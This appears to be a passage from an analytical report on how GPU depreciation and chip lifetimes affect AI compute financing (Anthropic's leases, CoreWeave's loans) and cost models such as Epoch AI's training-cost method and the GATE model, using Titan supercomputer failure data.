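Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies heavily on renting. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. These figures are from its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in that half-year, or 55 percent of its revenue.

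The length of a lease largely determines who loses if a chip becomes obsolete early. Anthropic leases equipment through the chip company Broadcom for five years. If much better chips arrive in the third year, Anthropic still owes rent for the fourth and fifth. The owner bears the risk after that. Under a separate agreement with SpaceX, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX therefore bears most of the risk under that agreement.

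Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing, but many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. As of June 2026, customers had signed contracts worth about $10.8 billion in future revenue. A fall in demand could therefore leave Anthropic paying for chips it can't use profitably, however long those chips last.

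Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders have protected themselves against this risk in one large deal. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loan, and the chips are the collateral. Broadcom has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last.

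Suppose Anthropic defaulted soon after the whole sum was lent, and the chips sold for $12 billion. The protected lenders would receive that money and Broadcom would pay them the other $18 billion, while the unprotected lenders would lose all $4.5 billion. The unprotected lenders earn 8.5 percent interest for taking this risk, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt.

### CoreWeave's loans

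Neoclouds are more exposed than hyperscalers because they borrow much of the money for their chips. CoreWeave usually signs up a customer for several years and then borrows against the contract. The customer's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loan. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the GPUs.

In early 2026 CoreWeave arranged one such loan of $8.5 billion, which it draws in stages. Part of it has a floating interest rate of 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. The loan is non-recourse, so the lenders can claim the assets that secure it but not CoreWeave's other assets if those don't cover the debt.

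The lenders rely mainly on the contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *The Second Contract* that the amount CoreWeave can borrow depends on its contracted revenue, and that the loan terms bar it from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. The terms also specify six-year straight-line depreciation with no residual value, in line with CoreWeave's accounts. But lenders generally want their money back in less than six years. Zeoli puts the repayment period for GPU-backed loans at three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract.

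CoreWeave depreciates its GPUs over six years, compared with five at Lambda and four at Nebius, which makes a large difference to its reported results. It had $46.7 billion of property and equipment in mid-2026, mostly GPUs, according to Fortune (2026). If $30 billion of this were new GPUs, the quarterly depreciation charge would be $1.25 billion over six years, $1.5 billion over five and $1.88 billion over four.

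CoreWeave lost $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). In this illustration, moving to Nebius's depreciation schedule would nearly double that loss but would not change the cash available to repay lenders.

Interest is a more immediate problem. CoreWeave's net interest expense was $846 million that quarter, or 23 percent of revenue, up from $640 million in the previous quarter. In November the company ruled out new unsecured debt for now, and one analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business", according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

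CoreWeave also gets money from its customers in advance. These advances came to $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Customers who pay in advance take on some of the lenders' risk, because they could lose money if CoreWeave failed before delivering the service.

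### If a customer leaves

Whether a chip can repay its loan depends on its rent. Suppose that a neocloud borrows $30,000 per chip and repays it evenly over five years, or $6,000 a year before interest. With Zeoli's 6,132 rented hours and running cost of $0.40 an hour, the chip brings in:

- at a rent of $2.35: ($2.35 − $0.40) × 6,132 ≈ $12,000 a year
- at a rent of $1.20: ($1.20 − $0.40) × 6,132 ≈ $4,900 a year

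The higher rent covers the repayment twice over, while the lower one falls $1,100 short. The break-even rent is about $1.38 an hour. Interest at 6 percent would add $1,800 in the first year and raise the break-even rent to $1.67. One-year H100 contracts fell to $1.70 in October 2025, so the rent from such a contract would barely have covered the repayment and interest.

A customer on a fixed contract owes the agreed rent even if market rents fall, so the danger for lenders is that the customer can't or won't pay. Suppose this happens after two years, when the neocloud still owes $18,000 per chip, and new customers will pay only $1.20. CoreWeave's shareholders would take the first loss, because all the cash from the chip would go to the lenders. But the lenders would still be owed $5,800 at the end of the fifth year, when the loan was due to end.

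The lenders' repayment now depends heavily on the chip's economic life. If the chip keeps earning $4,900 a year, the debt falls to about $1,300 after six years and is paid off early in the seventh. If it stops earning after three years, as Burry's argument implies, the lenders are still owed about $14,200. On a non-recourse loan, they can recover only what the chip sells for and lose the rest.

A customer who leaves at the end of a five-year contract does much less harm to lenders than one who leaves earlier, because the lenders have already been repaid. At that point, a sixth of the chip's cost has yet to be depreciated on CoreWeave's six-year schedule, and shareholders depend on the company finding another customer.

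CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives an average contract length of five years, up from four, and says that no customer accounts for more than 35 percent of its contracted future revenue, down from 85 percent a year earlier. That is an improvement, but CoreWeave still depends on a few large buyers. Microsoft, which also builds its own data centers, provided about 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors argue that such a customer will not renew at a price above its own cost of producing the same computing.

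Having more customers also gives lenders little protection against a general fall in demand for AI. Several customers might default at once, and the neocloud would have to replace them while rents and resale prices were falling. The contracts and the chips that secure the loans could therefore both lose value at the same time.

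## Depreciation in estimates of the cost of computing and in the GATE model

Lenders and shareholders care mostly about how long the chips last. An estimate of the cost of computing must also cover the building and its power and cooling equipment, which last much longer. Researchers who model AI progress need such estimates to work out how much computing a given amount of money will buy.

### Short-lived servers in long-lived buildings

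Servers and network equipment make up about 60 percent of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, and probably a larger share of its new spending, because servers leave the accounts sooner than buildings do. Goedecke puts whole server racks at 50 to 70 percent of data center spending, and land, power, cooling and other items at the rest, but gives no source for the split. The hyperscalers mostly depreciate servers over five or six years, and Microsoft now depreciates its buildings over 25 years.

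Suppose a $10 billion site consists of $6 billion of servers and $4 billion of buildings, power and cooling equipment that last 20 years. The long-lived assets cost $0.2 billion a year. The servers cost $1 billion a year if they last six years and $2 billion if they last three. The whole site therefore costs $1.2 billion or $2.2 billion a year, before interest, electricity and staff. A different mix changes the totals somewhat:

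| Servers' share of the $10 billion | Yearly cost if servers last 6 years | Yearly cost if servers last 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.08 billion | $1.92 billion |
| 60% | $1.20 billion | $2.20 billion |
| 70% | $1.32 billion | $2.48 billion |

When the owner replaces the chips, the land, the building and the grid connection stay. Much of the power and cooling equipment can stay too if the new servers draw about as much power as the old ones, but often they don't. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that AI servers already need much higher power density and more advanced cooling than ordinary servers. If a new chip draws twice as much power as the old one, a hall with a fixed power supply can run only half as many chips, and the cooling must remove twice as much heat from each.

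Short chip lives are more expensive if the site's power and cooling equipment has to be replaced along with the servers. If $1 billion of that equipment has to be replaced with every server generation, the site costs about $1.3 billion a year with six-year servers and $2.5 billion with three-year ones.

### Charging a training run for the value it uses up

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and Stanford researchers, charges each training run only for the value its chips lose during the run. A run may occupy its chips for only a few weeks or months, so charging it for their full price would greatly overstate its cost.

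They assume that chips lose value because better ones come out. GPUs had been delivering about 38 percent more performance per dollar each year, so an old chip's value falls by about 28 percent a year. The study expresses this as a rate r of 0.14 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year, and uses two formulas:

Value at start = purchase cost ÷ 10^(r × years since the chip became available)

Cost of run ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

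A year has 8,760 hours, and r × ln 10 is about 0.322. That is slightly more than 28 percent because the second formula ignores the chip's loss of value during the run, which makes little difference for short runs.

BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, took 1,161,261 chip-hours on 384 A100s. At $15,000 for the chip, multiplied by 1.66 to cover the server and by 1.23 to cover the network, each A100 cost about $30,600. Training began about 1.6 years after the chip became available, when it would have kept 60 percent of its value, or $18,400. The run therefore cost

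$18,400 × (1,161,261 ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 ≈ $785,000

which is close to the $0.8 million that Cottier and colleagues report. All 384 chips together would have cost $11.8 million. On a six-year straight-line schedule the same chip-hours would cost about $680,000, and on a three-year schedule $1.35 million.

The BLOOM project also provides a rough check on the method. The project had a budget of €3 million, and the final training run used 37 percent of the project's energy, which suggests the run cost about $1.2 million. The method's estimate was a third lower, while an estimate based on cloud rental prices was $2 million, or two-thirds higher. Across all the models in the study, estimates from cloud prices were on average about twice as high as the method's, partly because developers often own their chips or negotiate discounts.

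The choice of r has a limited effect on the estimates, because a higher rate makes chips lose more of their value during the training run but also makes them worth less when it starts. On average, Cottier and colleagues' estimates fell by 15 percent when they used a rate of 0.10 and rose by 10 percent when they used 0.18. For chips that are about three years old when training starts, small changes in the rate make almost no difference.

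Prices of used A100s fit the 28 percent rate well. At that rate, an A100 would keep 15 percent of its launch price after almost six years, close to the 16 percent at which the 40-gigabyte version was selling. The V100 lost value much faster. It sold for $60 in March 2026, when the same rate would have left it worth about $760.

The method leaves out several costs of owning a cluster, including interest, the data center building and its staff, and the hours when the chips sit idle. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's training hardware cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run's share of that cost, plus electricity, was only $40 million.

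### A compute stock that shrinks by 30 percent a year

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses depreciation for another purpose. The model tracks the compute stock, the total capacity of installed chips, in operations per year. Its equation for the stock is

dQ/dt = I · H − δ · Q

Here Q is the compute stock, I is yearly investment in new chips, H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of chips can perform, and δ is the depreciation rate, set at 30 percent a year. If the stock is 100 units and new chips add 50 units a year, the stock initially grows at 20 units a year.

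Without new purchases, a fraction e^(−0.3t) of the stock would remain after t years. The average unit of capacity lasts 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3 years, and half the stock would be gone after ln 2 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.3 years.

| Years after purchase | Capacity left at a 30 percent rate | Book value left on a six-year straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 83% |
| 2 | 55% | 67% |
| 3 | 41% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 33% |
| 5 | 22% | 17% |
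| 6 | 17% | 0% |

The 30 percent rate differs from ordinary accounting depreciation, even though the two columns are similar. The first column shows remaining capacity, and the second shows cost that the company has not yet depreciated. A company with a six-year schedule expects its chips to do roughly the same amount of work throughout the six years, whereas in the model they would lose five-sixths of their capacity by the end.

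If the stock depreciates at a rate δ and grows steadily at a continuous rate g, replacing lost capacity takes up a share δ ÷ (δ + g) of each year's spending.

| Growth of the stock per year | Share replacing old capacity, δ = 5% | δ = 15% | δ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 61% | 76% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% | 43% |
| 100% | 7% | 18% | 30% |

Cutting the depreciation rate from 30 to 5 percent reduces the purchases needed by a quarter when the stock doubles every year, but by almost two-thirds when it grows 10 percent a year. An error in the depreciation rate therefore distorts a forecast of a mature industry more than one of the current boom.

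*GATE* magnifies the effect because it makes fast purchasing disproportionately expensive, to reflect bottlenecks in chip manufacturing. With its default settings, buying a fraction x of the existing stock in a year costs

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8

times what the whole stock would cost at normal prices. Replacing 30 percent of the stock costs 69 percent of its full price, while replacing 15 percent costs 23 percent. Halving the depreciation rate thus cuts the cost of keeping the stock constant by two-thirds.

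### What happened to Titan's GPUs

The 30 percent figure is based on Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, which ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* divides one by 2.8 years, the average life it gives for Titan's GPUs. That comes to 36 percent, which the paper rounds down to 30. More seriously, 2.8 years can't be the average life of all Titan's GPUs.

The paper cites *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), which analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation (a GPU-year is one GPU running for one year). If GPUs failed every 2.8 years on average, there should have been about 36,000 failures. Titan ran 18,688 GPUs at a time and used somewhat more than 30,000 in all.

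The actual number of failures was far lower. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 first failed with an uncorrectable memory error and 1,127 by losing their connection to the rest of the computer. The other 15,099, or 78 percent, had no recorded failure of either kind. Only a few of the GPUs installed later failed.

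That is about four first failures per 100 GPU-years, which would mean an average life of more than 20 years if the rate stayed constant. The 2.8 years may be an average over only the GPUs that failed, or the average time each GPU spent in the machine. Either way, it excludes how much longer the working GPUs could have run.

Four percent is probably too low because Oak Ridge removed many GPUs before they could fail. A more cautious estimate counts every GPU removed early. If a little over 30,000 GPUs passed through 18,688 positions, Oak Ridge replaced at least 11,300 of them, or about 11 per 100 GPU-years. This is still little more than a third of the rate in the model, even though it includes thousands of GPUs that were working when they were removed.

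Most of the trouble with Titan's GPUs came from one manufacturing defect. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues explain in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the fault was on the card that carried the GPU, not in the chip itself. Min and colleagues identify it as failing resistors. The fault became a serious problem only after several years. By July 2017, Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 GPUs, choosing those that Nvidia's model predicted would fail soonest.

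The yearly rates below are calculated from failure counts that Zimmer and colleagues give. The last two rows use rounded counts from a simplified example in their paper.

| Titan's GPUs | Failures | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 18,688, early years | 1 every 7 days | 0.3% |
| All 18,688, at the peak of the defect | 12 a day | 23% |
| 9,500 newer ones, after the replacements | 1 a day | 4% |
| 9,188 older ones, after the replacements | 5 a day | 20% |

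Titan's rate of GPU loss stayed below 30 percent a year even at its peak, when a known defect was spreading through the machine. The rate varied about eightyfold over time, so no constant rate describes it well. Min and colleagues warn against pooling the GPUs installed before and after 2016, because the two groups failed for different reasons.

GPU survival also depended on position. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom. Goedecke reads from the survival curves that more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the bottom cage were still working after three years. After six years, over 90 percent had survived in that cage's best-cooled positions and over 60 percent in its worst. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, shows lower survival in the top cage. At the GATE model's rate, 41 percent would have survived three years and 17 percent six.

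These curves partly account for GPUs that Oak Ridge removed early. But if it removed those closest to failure, the curves may still be too optimistic. Titan is also an old machine, and its defect may have been unusual, since A100s at the Delta supercomputer were replaced at a much lower rate of 0.4 percent a year.

### Losing value and losing capacity

*GATE* gives a second reason for the high rate, which is that rapid innovation makes old hardware obsolete. Obsolescence is a good reason for a chip's price to fall, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations the chip can perform each second, and the model measures its stock in operations.

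The model already accounts for hardware progress through H, which rises as chips improve and applies only to new purchases. At the start of a simulation, a million dollars buys chips that perform 10²⁴ operations a year, and H grows by 27.5 percent a year. If H kept growing at that pace for three years, the same capacity would cost about $440,000 new. The old chips would have lost more than half their value, although they would still do as much work as before.

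With a 30 percent depreciation rate, the model also removes 59 percent of those operations over the three years. Replacing the remaining operations would cost about $180,000. Together, the two effects reduce the value of the chips by 44 percent a year, whereas the price of a used A100 fell by an average of 27 percent a year. If the 30 percent is meant to include obsolescence, the model counts hardware progress twice.

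The 28 percent in Cottier and colleagues' study is a loss of value due entirely to better chips, so it measures something different from the model's 30 percent, though the two figures are close. The study leaves out hardware failures because Nvidia repairs or replaces faulty chips under warranty. Applying this rate to the compute stock would remove chips that still work.

Obsolescence does reduce capacity when owners switch off old chips, which can make sense if a newer chip would earn more from the same power. In the model, scarce power at a data center never leads owners to retire chips, because the only physical limit on computing is the heat that the Earth can safely absorb, which is far above current levels. A higher depreciation rate could account for such retirements. The right rate depends on how fast the stock is growing, because in a fast-growing stock few chips are old enough to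 retire.

Suppose no chip ever fails, but owners scrap every chip at a fixed age L. A constant depreciation rate of g ÷ (e^(gL) − 1) would give the same stock of chips. With no growth (g = 0), that rate is 1 ÷ L.

| Growth of the stock per year | Equivalent rate if owners scrap chips after 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 17% | 4% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% |

A 30 percent depreciation rate is therefore about right if chips last just over three years and the stock has stopped growing. If the stock doubles every year, the same rate implies that owners scrap chips after only 1.7 years. That is well short of even the pessimistic three-year estimates of economic life, and few owners would switch off chips so soon while demand was growing that fast.

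Another problem is that *GATE* includes data centers in its investment in computing but has no separate stock for them, so the cost of a building depreciates as fast as the chips inside it. Other physical capital in the model, such as factories and offices, depreciates at 6.5 percent a year. *GATE* gives a plausible range of 0.3 to 20 percent for that rate but no range for the depreciation of computing.

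Epoch AI says in the documentation for GATE that the model's predictions depend on its assumptions, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. For example, a lower depreciation rate wouldn't change the feedback loop in which automation funds more computing and more computing allows more automation. But each dollar of investment would provide more computing, and the difference would grow as the boom slowed.

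Elsewhere, *GATE* assumes a much longer chip life of ten years. It uses this figure to set a ceiling on how many operations per year a dollar of hardware could ever buy. Dividing a limit of about 10²⁴ operations per dollar over a processor's whole life by ten years gives 10²³ a year. At the 30 percent rate, only 5 percent of a chip's capacity would be left after ten years. A life of 3.3 years would make the ceiling three times as high, but that difference is small compared with the paper's own range of 10²¹ to 10²⁵ for the ceiling.
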